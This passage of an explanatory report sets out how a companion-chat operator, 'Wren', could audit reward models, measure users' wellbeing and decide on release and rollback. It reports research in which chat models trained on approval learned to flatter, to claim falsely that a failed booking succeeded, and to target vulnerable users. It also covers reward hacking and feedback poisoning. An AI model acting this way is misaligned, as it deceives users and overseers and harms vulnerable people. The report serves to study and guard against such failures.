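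The problem can also come from the conversations used as prompts. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chat model was copying emojis from earlier turns in the conversation. Retraining the reward model would not have fixed this, so Meta also cleans the conversations it uses as prompts.

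To find out whether the reward model favors a feature, Wren can remove that feature from a reply, leave the rest unchanged and score the reply again. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies a strict test of this kind, treating a comparison as unstable if any change that preserves the meaning reverses which reply scores higher. Wren might track the length of replies and how often they name a feeling, praise the user, ask a question or say goodbye. It should track these separately by language, because Meta found that its reward model favored English replies even when the user wrote in Hindi, and had to collect extra comparisons to correct this.

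A reward model can be exploited even when counts of features such as lists and emojis look normal, because those counts miss habits such as inventing details. When Wang and colleagues removed eight features, including formatting, disclaimers and closing summaries, they accounted for only 6–30% of the unsupported gain. Formatting alone explained 35% of the gain for the Qwen chat model with the Qwen reward model, partly offset by other features, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Penalizing length didn't solve the problem either, since it cut the win rate to 60.4%.

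### When and how to retrain

Wren should write its rules for retraining before it sees the results of an audit. The thresholds below are examples, and Wren should adjust them to the number of labels it can collect.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on new conversations falls by 5 points or more, but old comparisons get the same labels as before | Add the new labels to the old ones and retrain |
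| People now judge many old comparisons differently | Retrain with less weight on old labels |
| The reward model overrates the new version by 8 points or more | Stop training on this reward, label the new version's replies and retrain |
| The two reward models diverge or a style count jumps | Label more replies before deciding |
| The chat model, prompt format or memory system changes | Repeat the audit before using the reward again |

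Detecting a fall from 72% to 67% with 80% probability takes about 1,300 comparisons in each set. With 600, Wren will miss a fall of that size more often than it detects one, so it should collect more labels when a result is close to a threshold.

The best use of old labels depends on why the reward model failed. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and then retraining the chat model. Overoptimization shrank but never disappeared, with most of the improvement in the first three rounds. Pooling comparisons from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones. However, a fixed gold model supplied all the labels, so the simulated preferences never changed and old labels stayed valid.

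Where preferences do change, an operator can give old labels less weight. *Controllable AI* describes evidence that exponential down-weighting helps in this situation. With a half-life of six months, a year-old label would count a quarter as much as a new one. This shouldn't be the default, however. In Meta's batches, the old labels remained compatible with the new ones, so giving them less weight would have discarded useful information.

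If the chat model has been exploiting the reward, the new labels must cover the replies it writes now. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces overoptimization to the growing difference between the replies the reward model learned from and those it later scores. In its experiments, periodically retraining the reward model during training, with more weight on comparisons typical of the current chat model, improved results in summarization and chat. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains the reward model on comparisons between replies from before and after each update. Wren's third set of comparisons already has this form, so Wren can add part of that set to the training data and keep the rest for testing.

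Wren also has to choose which chat model to train next. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original supervised model was reliable, whereas models trained from other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Training version B further with a corrected reward model may therefore not undo the habits it learned from the faulty one.

A retrained reward model needs one more test before Wren relies on it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that accuracy on comparisons may not match usefulness in practice. Wren can have version A draft 16 replies to each of several hundred prompts, let the old and the retrained reward models each choose one, and ask people which choice they prefer. This costs much less than a full training run and exposes errors that appear only when a reward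 model picks from many replies.

While this work continues, Wren can keep running version A without further training. Pinterest uses a similar fallback for a system that adjusts the weights in its recommendations. According to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), the system needs retraining only when the components it controls change or their predictions shift substantially. When that happens, Pinterest can serve recommendations with fixed weights while it collects new data.

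## Testing whether the reward tracks users' wellbeing

Suppose Wren's reward model passes every check so far. It predicts an 80% chance of a thumbs-up for the reply that told the woman to cut off her sister, and 80% of users in her position do press thumbs-up. Its predictions also match fresh labels and a second reward model. Training on this reward would still produce more replies that she regrets a month later. The checks can't detect this because they all compare the reward with people's immediate judgment.

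Wren therefore has to find out whether versions that raise the reward also leave users better off weeks later. Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades, because their trials often measure an early result, such as tumor size, when the aim is to keep patients alive.

### When the proxy improves and the outcome gets worse

Statisticians call such a stand-in a surrogate outcome. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a good one. Applied to Wren, it requires

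$$Y \perp V \mid S$$

where $V$ is the version a user received, $S$ is the surrogate, such as the user's ratings, and $Y$ is later wellbeing. In words, if two groups of users gave the same ratings, knowing which group had version A and which had B doesn't help to predict their wellbeing. Ratings must also predict wellbeing in the first place. The criterion assumes that a version affects wellbeing only through ratings, which is rarely plausible. A guideline for medical trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

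*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what can happen when the criterion fails. Regulators approved a heart drug because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

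The paradox could arise in a chat system in several ways. A version may earn higher ratings but harm users in another way, such as by keeping them up at night. Ratings and wellbeing may share a cause, such as a cheerful temperament, so that raising ratings doesn't improve wellbeing. Or the benefit and the harm may fall on different people, if most users slightly prefer warmer replies while a few become dependent on them.

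The first of these is easy to work through. Suppose an update changes wellbeing, on a ten-point scale, according to

$$\text{wellbeing change} = 0.5 \times \text{rating change} - 0.02 \times \text{extra daily minutes}$$

An update that raises ratings by 0.4 points and adds 15 minutes of daily use lowers wellbeing by 0.1, because the higher ratings add 0.2 and the extra use subtracts 0.3. With the same gain in ratings but only 5 extra minutes, wellbeing would have risen by 0.1.

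Wren's existing data would not reveal the problem. Suppose that among current users, people who rate the app one point higher also use it 10 minutes longer. Their wellbeing is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points higher. From this pattern alone, an analyst would expect a 0.4-point gain in ratings to raise wellbeing by 0.12 points. The forecast would be wrong because the update adds 37.5 minutes of use per rating point, and wellbeing falls when that figure exceeds 25.

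### Combining several short-term measures

One remedy is to track the minutes as well. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for combining such measures. The analyst uses older data on people whose short-term measures and long-term outcome are both known to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measures. The analyst then calculates this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in a new experiment and compares the averages between versions. With a linear model, the difference between the averages is the sum of the short-term effects, each multiplied by its coefficient, as in the example with ratings and minutes.

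The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing besides chance and the users' recorded characteristics decides who gets which version. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** the short-term measures together satisfy Prentice's criterion.
- **Comparability:** the same short-term results predict the same long-term outcome in the old data and in the new experiment.

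The method can work well. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job training program in California and found that employment, earnings and welfare receipt over the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. In a business setting, *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index built from the first few months of data gave nearly the same estimates as actual revenue over 18 months. Decisions based directly on short-term revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice.

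The third assumption is the least likely to hold for a chat system. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on advertisements. If it learned from informative advertisements, it will overrate clickbait, which gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Similarly, Wren's index may have learned from version A, which got most of its thumbs-ups for useful advice. If version B gets them by flattery, the index will overrate B. Training the chat model on the index would make this worse, because it would reward any way of raising the short-term measures, including ways absent from the old data.

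Wren also can't check the second and third assumptions from short-term data alone. It needs at least some experiments in which it observes the long-term outcome too. This was a main conclusion of *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. It cites a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which methods based on ordinary user data often misjudged the long-term effect of advertising and sometimes got its direction wrong.

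### Whether people approve of replies that harm them

The surrogate paradox matters mainly when people don't give harmful replies low ratings. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of rated Claude conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. The pattern was similar across topics.

Ratings depended on whether the user had noticed a problem. They were still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had sent a message Claude drafted, or acted on its value judgment, and there were signs of harm. Users in these low-rated conversations often expressed regret, writing things like "it wasn't me". Since people rate a harmful reply lower once they recognize the harm, there is good reason to ask for a second rating some weeks later. The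 comparison can't show that users preferred the harmful replies to better ones, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

The researchers also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model trained on comparisons. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as a verdict on the user's partner, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted 32 replies to each, and the preference model chose the best from samples of increasing size. The share of disempowering replies among its choices barely rose or fell as the samples grew, whereas it would have risen if the model favored such replies.

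This result is less worrying than the users' ratings and doesn't support the claim that reward models in general favor harm. But it also means training on this reward would do little to remove such replies. The model that labeled the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small preference in either direction.

Experiments provide the best evidence that approval and benefit can diverge. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people in the United States discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns, then answer questions on seven-point scales. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed their actions or one that didn't. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

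| Measure | Effect of the sycophantic model (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

A reward trained on these quality ratings would favor the model that left people less willing to apologize or make amends. Two further experiments with 1,605 people, who imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, gave similar results. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

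This is strong evidence about people's immediate intentions, but not about their wellbeing. Cheng and colleagues did not find out whether anyone repaired a relationship or was happier for it, and some relationships are better left alone. The study also lacked a neutral model, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The figures therefore compare approval with disapproval and may overstate what Wren would gain by making its app merely less flattering.

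### A warning from 2024 and what followed

The simulation by Williams and colleagues showed early on that training on users' approval can teach a chat model to make false claims as well as to flatter. Besides the therapy-like conversations, the researchers built a task in which the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Simulated users gave poor ratings when it reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

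Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped most of the lies about bookings, but the chat model learned to talk users out of traveling instead. Reading the chat model's private reasoning would not have reliably exposed the problem in the therapy-like task, because that reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The model also learned to target vulnerable users when their background text gave no hint that they were gullible, so this finding is more robust than the setup suggests. Presumably other details set these users apart. Real users differ in many ways too, and a chat system with memory has many details to use.

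Later events have supported the general warning. In 2025, OpenAI's thumbs signal appears to have contributed to a sycophantic update, and training on Meta's heart signal led a chatbot to say goodbye too soon. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model spread false information to others. But none of this work tested whether a released model had learned to treat vulnerable users differently. The evidence for that part of the warning still comes from simulated users, because Williams and colleagues judged that an experiment with real users would be costly and possibly unethical.

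An operator can look for such targeting without deliberately training a harmful model, but only if it examines vulnerable users separately. For example, if an update raises WHO-5 scores by half a point for 98% of users and lowers them by 15 points for the other 2%, the average still rises by 0.19 points.

### The audit

Wren's audit treats every release as one experiment on the reward:

1. Randomly assign users to the current version or the new one, and invite a random sample from each group to complete WHO-5 before they start and again four weeks later.
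2. Score both versions' replies with the same reward model, and take the difference in average score. This is the reward effect.
3. Take the difference in WHO-5 scores, adjusted for starting scores. This is the wellbeing effect.
4. Repeat for each release, plot the releases as points on a chart, and fit a line through them.

The line is

$$\Delta W_j = a + b\,\Delta R_j + e_j$$

where $\Delta R_j$ and $\Delta W_j$ are the reward and wellbeing effects of release $j$. The slope $b$ estimates how much wellbeing rises with each extra point of reward. If it is zero or negative, raising the reward doesn't help users. The intercept $a$ is the expected change in wellbeing from an update that leaves the reward unchanged, and $e_j$ is what the line can't explain. If Wren retrains its reward model, it has to rescore the stored replies from earlier releases, since scores from two reward models are not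 in the same units.

A simple regression can show a relationship where none exists. Suppose users' average reward has a standard deviation of 1 point, their adjusted WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, and the correlation between them is 0.3. If Wren repeatedly compares two identical versions, chance will sometimes put more contented users in one group, which will then have both a higher reward and higher wellbeing. Across many such tests, the regression would associate each additional point of reward with 4.8 more points of wellbeing, although no version had any effect.

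Sigerson and colleagues recommend randomly splitting the users in each test in half, then measuring the reward effect in one half and the wellbeing effect in the other. The errors in the two estimates are then unrelated, though noise in the reward effect still pulls the slope toward zero. Wren can largely avoid this bias too, because scoring replies takes few resources and it can measure the reward effect on 200,000 users per version who aren't in the survey.

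Once Wren has a reliable line, it can estimate the risk that an update harms users despite a higher reward. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe measures of this kind. If the true effects scatter around the line with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the chance of harm is

$$P(\Delta W < 0) = \Phi\left(-\frac{a + b\,\Delta R}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $a$ is −0.5, $b$ is 5 and $\tau$ is 0.5. An update that raises the reward by 0.3 points should raise WHO-5 by 1 point, and the chance that it lowers wellbeing is about 2%. If the intercept is −1 among users who were vulnerable at the start, the same update should raise their scores by only half a point, with a 16% chance of harm. The slope is the same in both groups, so a team that compared only slopes would miss the difference.

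Wren needs more vulnerable users in the survey than a random sample would supply. If they make up a fifth of the 1,000 respondents per version, the smallest effect Wren could reliably detect among them is about 4.5 points. If Wren invites enough of them to make up half the respondents, the smallest detectable effect falls to 2.8 points. Wren must then reweight the answers when it calculates the average for all users.

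### What to conclude from too little data

Most operators will have too few releases to fit a useful line. Suppose Wren's updates typically change average WHO-5 scores by half a point in either direction. With 1,000 respondents per version, chance alone typically moves the measured effect by 0.7 points. Even if the true wellbeing effects followed the reward perfectly, the measured effects would correlate with it at only about 0.57. The table shows the usual 95% interval around that correlation.

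| Releases tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.45 to 0.94 |
| 12 | −0.01 to 0.86 |
| 22 | 0.20 to 0.80 |

After six releases, Wren could not distinguish a perfect reward from a harmful one. It would need about 22 releases and 44,000 completed surveys for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship between the reward and users' wellbeing. Sigerson and colleagues point out that platforms also tend to stop tests early when they are going badly. As a result, the updates that would reveal most about harm are often missing from the data.

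Low response rates can also bias the results, and sending more invitations won't fix this. Suppose an update lowers the scores of 5% of users by 10 points, an average loss of 0.5 across all users. If these users are half as likely as others to answer, they will make up only 2.6% of respondents, and the survey will show a loss of 0.26. As with users who leave, Wren can follow up with a random sample of nonresponders, for example by phone.

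A single test can still rule out large harm. If version B's users score 0.3 points lower than version A's, the interval for the difference runs from about −1.7 to 1.1, which excludes the 2-point fall that Wren set as the smallest change that would matter. But one test can't establish whether the reward tracks wellbeing in general, so Wren should report the two conclusions separately.

It is often better to compare versions that differ more than ordinary updates do. Wren could train several versions that differ only in how much weight they give the reward, as Meta did with hearts, and assign them to consenting adults for four weeks. If the highest weight lowered WHO-5 scores by 2 points compared with zero weight, a study the size of Wren's original one would probably detect the difference. This would also test the effect of training on the reward more directly, because ordinary releases change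 many things at once. Wren would need to check the versions for dangerous replies first and stop the study if participants got worse.

If even this is too expensive, Wren can measure outcomes that change sooner, such as whether users are glad they took the advice. It then has to assume that these outcomes lead to better wellbeing, and should state this assumption when it reports the result.

### Whether coming back is evidence of benefit

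Some operators would object that Wren already measures long-term benefit through retention. People can be wrong about a single reply, but someone who returns every week for a year has had many chances to notice if the app isn't helping. Measuring retention also covers every user, requires no survey and respects people's own choices.

Evidence from other platforms partly supports this. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook sent people only the notifications most relevant to them. Time spent on the site fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group after a year. In another experiment, Facebook switched off, for a random group of users, some of the rules that demoted clickbait and other poor content. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. People seem to tire of material that wastes their time, so long-term retention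 is a better guide than early clicks. However, both experiments measured only activity on the platform, not whether anyone was better off.

Repeated use of a product is weaker evidence that it improves users' wellbeing when the product can create a need for itself. Anderson and colleagues describe a smoker who enjoys smoking but dislikes the habit and worries about its effects. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic model made people more likely to return and less willing to repair a relationship. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of severely dependent users who kept returning to Claude despite saying they meant to act independently. Retention can also fall for good reasons, such as when a lonely user makes friends and stops needing the app.

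Wren can test the claim in two ways. The first is to run the audit with retention in place of the reward. If versions that keep more users also improve wellbeing, including among users who were vulnerable at the start, retention deserves some weight. This test needs as many releases as the original audit, but no extra surveys.

In the second test, Wren asks regular users whether they would stop using the app for a month. It excludes anyone at risk, randomly assigns half of the volunteers to pause, and surveys both groups at the end of week four, when the first days of missing the app are over. If those who kept using it score higher on WHO-5, regular use is probably helping them. If those who paused score higher, their earlier regular use was poor evidence that the app helped them. Volunteers may be less attached to the app than other users, so the result may not apply to the heaviest users.

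Before the pause, Wren should also ask everyone whether they would like to use the app more, less or about the same. Users who say "less" and keep returning are the clearest exception to the argument from choice. If an update raises retention mainly among them, Wren shouldn't count the increase as a benefit.

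## Deciding on release, rollback and reporting

By release day, Wren has results from the harness, the reward-model audit and a small A/B test, whose users supply the first readings for the dashboard. Survey answers arrive weeks later. Someone has to use all this to decide whether to release the new version, hold it back or withdraw it.

As with the wellbeing measures, a single weighted total could hide harm in one area when others improve. Wren therefore sets blocking limits for each instrument separately, and a version has to pass all of them. Each extra limit adds a chance of a false alarm. A harmless version with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent limits would have about a 40% chance of failing at least one. For this reason, Wren sets only a few blocking limits and treats everything else as a warning that someone has to investigate.

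### When the instruments disagree

| What Wren sees | Likeliest causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test good, harness worse | Users like the fault, as with flattery. Or the fault appears only in crises, which are rare in the A/B test | Rerun the old version with the same simulator and grader, then read the failed conversations |
| Dashboard worse, harness unchanged | The scenarios don't cover the fault, the mix of users has changed, or the grader has drifted | Compare with users held back on the old version, and rerun the grader on its fixed labeled set |
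| Reward rising, surveys flat | The reward model overrates the new replies, approval doesn't lead to wellbeing, or the survey is too small | Have people compare replies from both versions blind, and check which effects the survey can rule out |
| Surveys worse, dashboard flat | The harm happens outside the chat, or distressed users have left | Compare departures and response rates by version, and phone some of those who left |
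| All measures good, testers uneasy | Nobody is measuring the fault | Ask for examples and count how often each version does the same thing |

For the combination in the top row, the A/B result shouldn't override the harness result. This combination is the most tempting to approve because only the A/B test has real users, but that test includes few crises and the harness is built around them. When the dashboard results get worse and the harness results don't, Wren should treat the decline as real once it has ruled out the grader and the mix of users as causes. A rising reward with flat surveys is less urgent. Wren can leave the current version running, but it should stop training on that reward until it knows the cause.

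### Limits set before the results

Wren writes down its limits, and how quickly it must respond, before anyone sees a result for version B.

| Measure | Warning | Blocks release or triggers rollback | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, crisis scenarios | A new kind of failure | Any reply that encourages self-harm | At once |
| Harness, other scenarios | B fails more often than A | The tests can't rule out a rise of 2 percentage points | Before release |
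| Reward-model audit | Overrates B by 4 points | Overrates B by 8 points | Before release |
| Weekly reliance flags, B minus A | 0.04 points | 0.06 points, if clinicians confirm the rise | Pause within 24 hours, decide within 72 |
| WHO-5 at week four | B lower by 1 point | B lower by 2 points | One week |

A limit also has to settle who bears the risk when results are uncertain. Suppose version A fails in 4.0% of 1,000 independent harness runs and version B in 4.5%. The 95% interval for B's failure rate minus A's runs from −1.3 to 2.3 percentage points. If Wren blocked only versions it had shown to be worse, B would pass. Under Wren's rule in the table, B has to wait because the interval includes a 2-point rise. With 2,000 runs per version and the same failure rates, the interval would narrow to −0.75 to 1.75 points, and B would pass. Wren's rule is better for a release decision because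 a small test then delays the operator instead of exposing users to a version that may be worse.

Stopping a release should be easier than continuing one. Anyone on call can pause a rollout or restore the old version without asking permission. Nobody can override the limit on replies that encourage self-harm. If a version exceeds it, engineers have to fix the fault and run the tests again. Overriding any other limit requires two named people, one of them a clinician with no responsibility for growth, to record their reasons and an expiry date. A good A/B result doesn't count as a reason, because the limits were set on the assumption that users might like a harmful version.

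Testers' unease can't have a numerical limit, so the rule is that every written warning gets a written answer before release. Either someone measures the behavior, or a named person accepts the risk and explains why. Management can still disagree with the testers, but it must record the disagreement.

### One release, from tests to rollback

Version B passes the harness, failing in 3.4% of 2,000 independent runs, compared with 4.0% for A. The reward model overrates B by 5 points, which is a warning sign. Thumbs-up ratings are higher for B in the small A/B test, but one tester writes that B "keeps making appointments with me". Wren finds that B ends 30% of test conversations by asking the user to come back and report how something went, compared with 4% for A.

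Nobody knows whether this behavior is bad. Good friends do it too, and the rubric doesn't count it as a failure. The release lead accepts the risk in writing, provided the rollout stays at 10% of users for a full week.

In the first week, B goes to a random 1% of Wren's million users. The grader flags 33 of these 10,000 people for reliance. At A's rate of 0.28%, the expected count would be 28. Such a count typically varies by five through chance alone, so this stage can reveal only large faults. In the second week, B goes to 100,000 people. The grader flags 360 of them, or 0.36%, which is 0.08 percentage points above A's rate, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.12. The alarm goes off on Monday morning.

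The engineer on call stops the rollout. By Wednesday, clinicians have read the de-identified messages of 200 flagged users from each version, without knowing which version each user had. They confirm reliance in 100 of A's users and 104 of B's. If B's warmer style had only led the grader to flag more users by mistake, about 39% of B's flags would have been correct, instead of 52%. The rise in reliance is therefore real, and amounts to about 47 more reliant users a week among the 100,000. After a full release, it would have been about 470.

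Before restoring A that afternoon, Wren checks that A's own flag rate has been steady, since restoring the previous version helps only if that version was sound. It also hides the notes that B stored in the app's memory of each user, because A would otherwise read them and start following up on appointments that B had made. The clinicians then write harness scenarios in which a user has a reason to see a friend instead of reporting back to the app.

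### Harm from changing or withdrawing a version

Wren's rollback takes away a version that most of the 100,000 people had used for less than ten days, and the first 10,000 for just over two weeks. The loss can be much greater when an operator changes a companion that people have known for years. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning, and companions that used to flirt back began changing the subject. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 forum posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive posts from 24 to 60 because people were posting more overall. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by about one point over the same weeks a year earlier. Seven weeks after the removal, Replika let existing users go back to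 the old behavior. In a follow-up experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the option to revert reduced mourning but did not eliminate it.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects across many companies. They compiled 30 changes that had disrupted users' relationships with an AI. For 19 of these, they examined a total of 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used three unaffected forums to help account for wider trends. On average, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5% after a change, with an uncertainty interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 2% of posts had expressed such thoughts before, about 2.2% would do so afterward. The odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%.

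The kind of change mattered more than the average suggests. When a company removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model or romantic conversation, the odds ratio for suicidal expression was 1.46 times as high as for other changes. When the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, the odds ratio for loneliness was 1.49 times as high as when it did.

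These figures describe forums, so they can't show how many people became ill. Upset users post more, and a text classifier may misread someone who writes that the company killed her friend. Do and colleagues also included most changes only if users had publicly complained, which probably exaggerates the average effect, and 19 events is a small sample for separating four risk factors. The results still give an operator good reason to ask what a change takes away, however small it looks to engineers. Wren's rollback is mild by that standard. Do and colleagues classed the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as taking little away, because users kept the same model and functions.

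The retirement of GPT-4o was a bigger loss. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Posting peaked around the second removal, so two weeks' notice didn't prevent the protest. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 6,270 accounts wrote these posts, and Wu had not finished checking the language model that coded the posts. The numbers therefore describe a committed group and are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole.

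Being forced to switch seems to have angered people separately from the loss itself. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% expressed reliance on it for work. Demands for users' rights appeared in 52% of posts that described the switch as forced or imposed, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts described the switch as forced or imposed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

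For some people, a replacement doesn't help. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support. One had built a romantic companion on GPT-4o. After OpenAI withdrew the model, he tried to recreate her on another platform and described the result as "a xerox of a Xerox".

None of this is a reason to keep a harmful version running. Keeman and Keeman relay one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Losing access may also benefit some people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), participants who temporarily gave up AI were less lonely than a control group, and the difference remained two weeks after the break ended. But they had agreed to a temporary break, which is very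 different from losing a companion permanently.

The timing of a rollback matters most, because version B does harm every week it runs, while distress after a withdrawal often fades. In the Reddit data, anxiety, depression and stress fell back faster after the changes that had removed part of a relationship than after the others. Each month of delay also gives more people time to grow attached. Keeping the early stages of a release small therefore reduces the harm from a rollback as well as the harm from a bad version.

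### Warning users and following them afterward

An operator planning a routine retirement can warn users in advance. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced feelings of loss, especially among strongly attached users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual rollouts, announced retirement dates and a short period with both versions available. Lai adds archives and optional access to the old model. Wren could announce a retirement a month ahead, let users export their conversations, and keep both versions running for the final two weeks.

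A safety rollback allows none of this, so the message to users matters more. It should also make clear whether the change is final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied Reddit posts about the end of AI relationships and found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to undo it. A user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after an update. This doesn't contradict the Replika experiment, in which people had a real option to revert. False hope of reversing a change is probably worse than either a working option to revert or a clear ending.

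Wren sends this message under the company's name: "We have moved you back to the earlier version of Wren. The newer one was leading some people to rely on the app too much. It will not return. Your conversations are still here." The message also includes ways to reach a person at Wren and to find help elsewhere. The companion doesn't deliver the news, because a farewell in its voice could make users feel they had abandoned it.

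Wren then surveys the people it moved from B to A, one week and four weeks after the move, alongside people who had A throughout. Wren assigned B at random, so any later difference between the groups reflects the combined effects of using B and losing it. To separate these effects, Wren would have to leave some people on B, which it can't justify.

Many users will not answer the survey. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users (37%) completed a second survey about a year after the first. At the same rate, inviting 2,000 people from each group would give Wren about 740 answers per group, enough to detect a difference of about 2.3 points on WHO-5. That would reveal serious harm to the average user but could easily miss the few who were most distressed by the loss. Wren should therefore also invite everyone the grader had flagged on B and report their answers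 separately.

### What the law requires

American law on these systems is new and mostly made by states. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts about 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026. By the end of July, governors had signed 16 of them, and Congress had not passed any chatbot bills.

| Law | Systems covered | Main duties | Nearest instrument |
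|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (2025) | AI companions | Reasonable efforts to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Live detection |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots, except some products such as smart speakers and video games | A protocol against suicide and self-harm content, extra protection for minors, and annual reports from July 2027 | A small part of a dashboard |
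| State laws signed in 2026 | Varies, often with exemptions for customer service and business tools | Commonly crisis protocols, reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and reports on safety measures and incidents | Part of a dashboard |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Emotion recognition from biometric data and, separately, general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Monitoring of high-risk systems after release, and adversarial testing of the general-purpose models | Dashboard for the former, harness for the latter |

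The provisions JCOTS lists as common to most state proposals include no audit of reward models and no rule on when to withdraw a version. They also focus on crises, so an operator could comply fully without measuring loneliness or reliance. California requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A raw count like this is hard to interpret alone, so Wren should also publish its number of users and the detector's error rates.

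The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so its emotion-recognition rules cover an app that judges mood from a user's voice or face but not one that works only from the words a user types. A covered system generally counts as high-risk, so its provider needs a plan for monitoring it after release, and the people exposed to it must be told. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so operators need to check the current start date.

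Enforcement may be weak. JCOTS notes that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are unclear, that the states lack a technical agency to clarify them and oversee audits, and that attorneys general have few resources to spare.

### Outside audit and users' privacy

Everything so far relies on Wren judging itself honestly. Vecchione and colleagues want public funding for outside evaluations, access to interaction data for independent researchers, a formal record of every model change, and incident reports that include detectors' error rates. They acknowledge that they began the study believing current governance was inadequate, and interviews with 18 people can't show which remedy would work. But their case for a record of changes is strong even without the interviews, because users and researchers can't connect a harm to an update they don't know about.

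Giving outside auditors access to records conflicts with privacy, since people tell these systems things they tell nobody else. Vecchione and colleagues would bar companies from training on sensitive emotional conversations unless users consent and can later withdraw that consent. They would also allow investigators only narrowly defined access to records. The conflict is more serious when auditors check some instruments than others.

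An auditor can test Wren's chat model with simulated users, without seeing any real conversations. It can also audit the reward model by having paid volunteers compare replies to invented problems. Only the dashboard depends on private messages. To audit it, the auditor can run its own code on Wren's servers and take away only totals, then check the grader on conversations from users who gave permission. This leaves some doubt about how accurate the grader is on conversations from users who refused.

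One useful audit doesn't require reading any conversations. Before each release, Wren could give the auditor its limits and the names of the people who may override them. Afterward, the auditor would compare these with the results and with what Wren did. This would show whether an operator loosened a limit after seeing the results, but not whether the limits were too lax to begin with.

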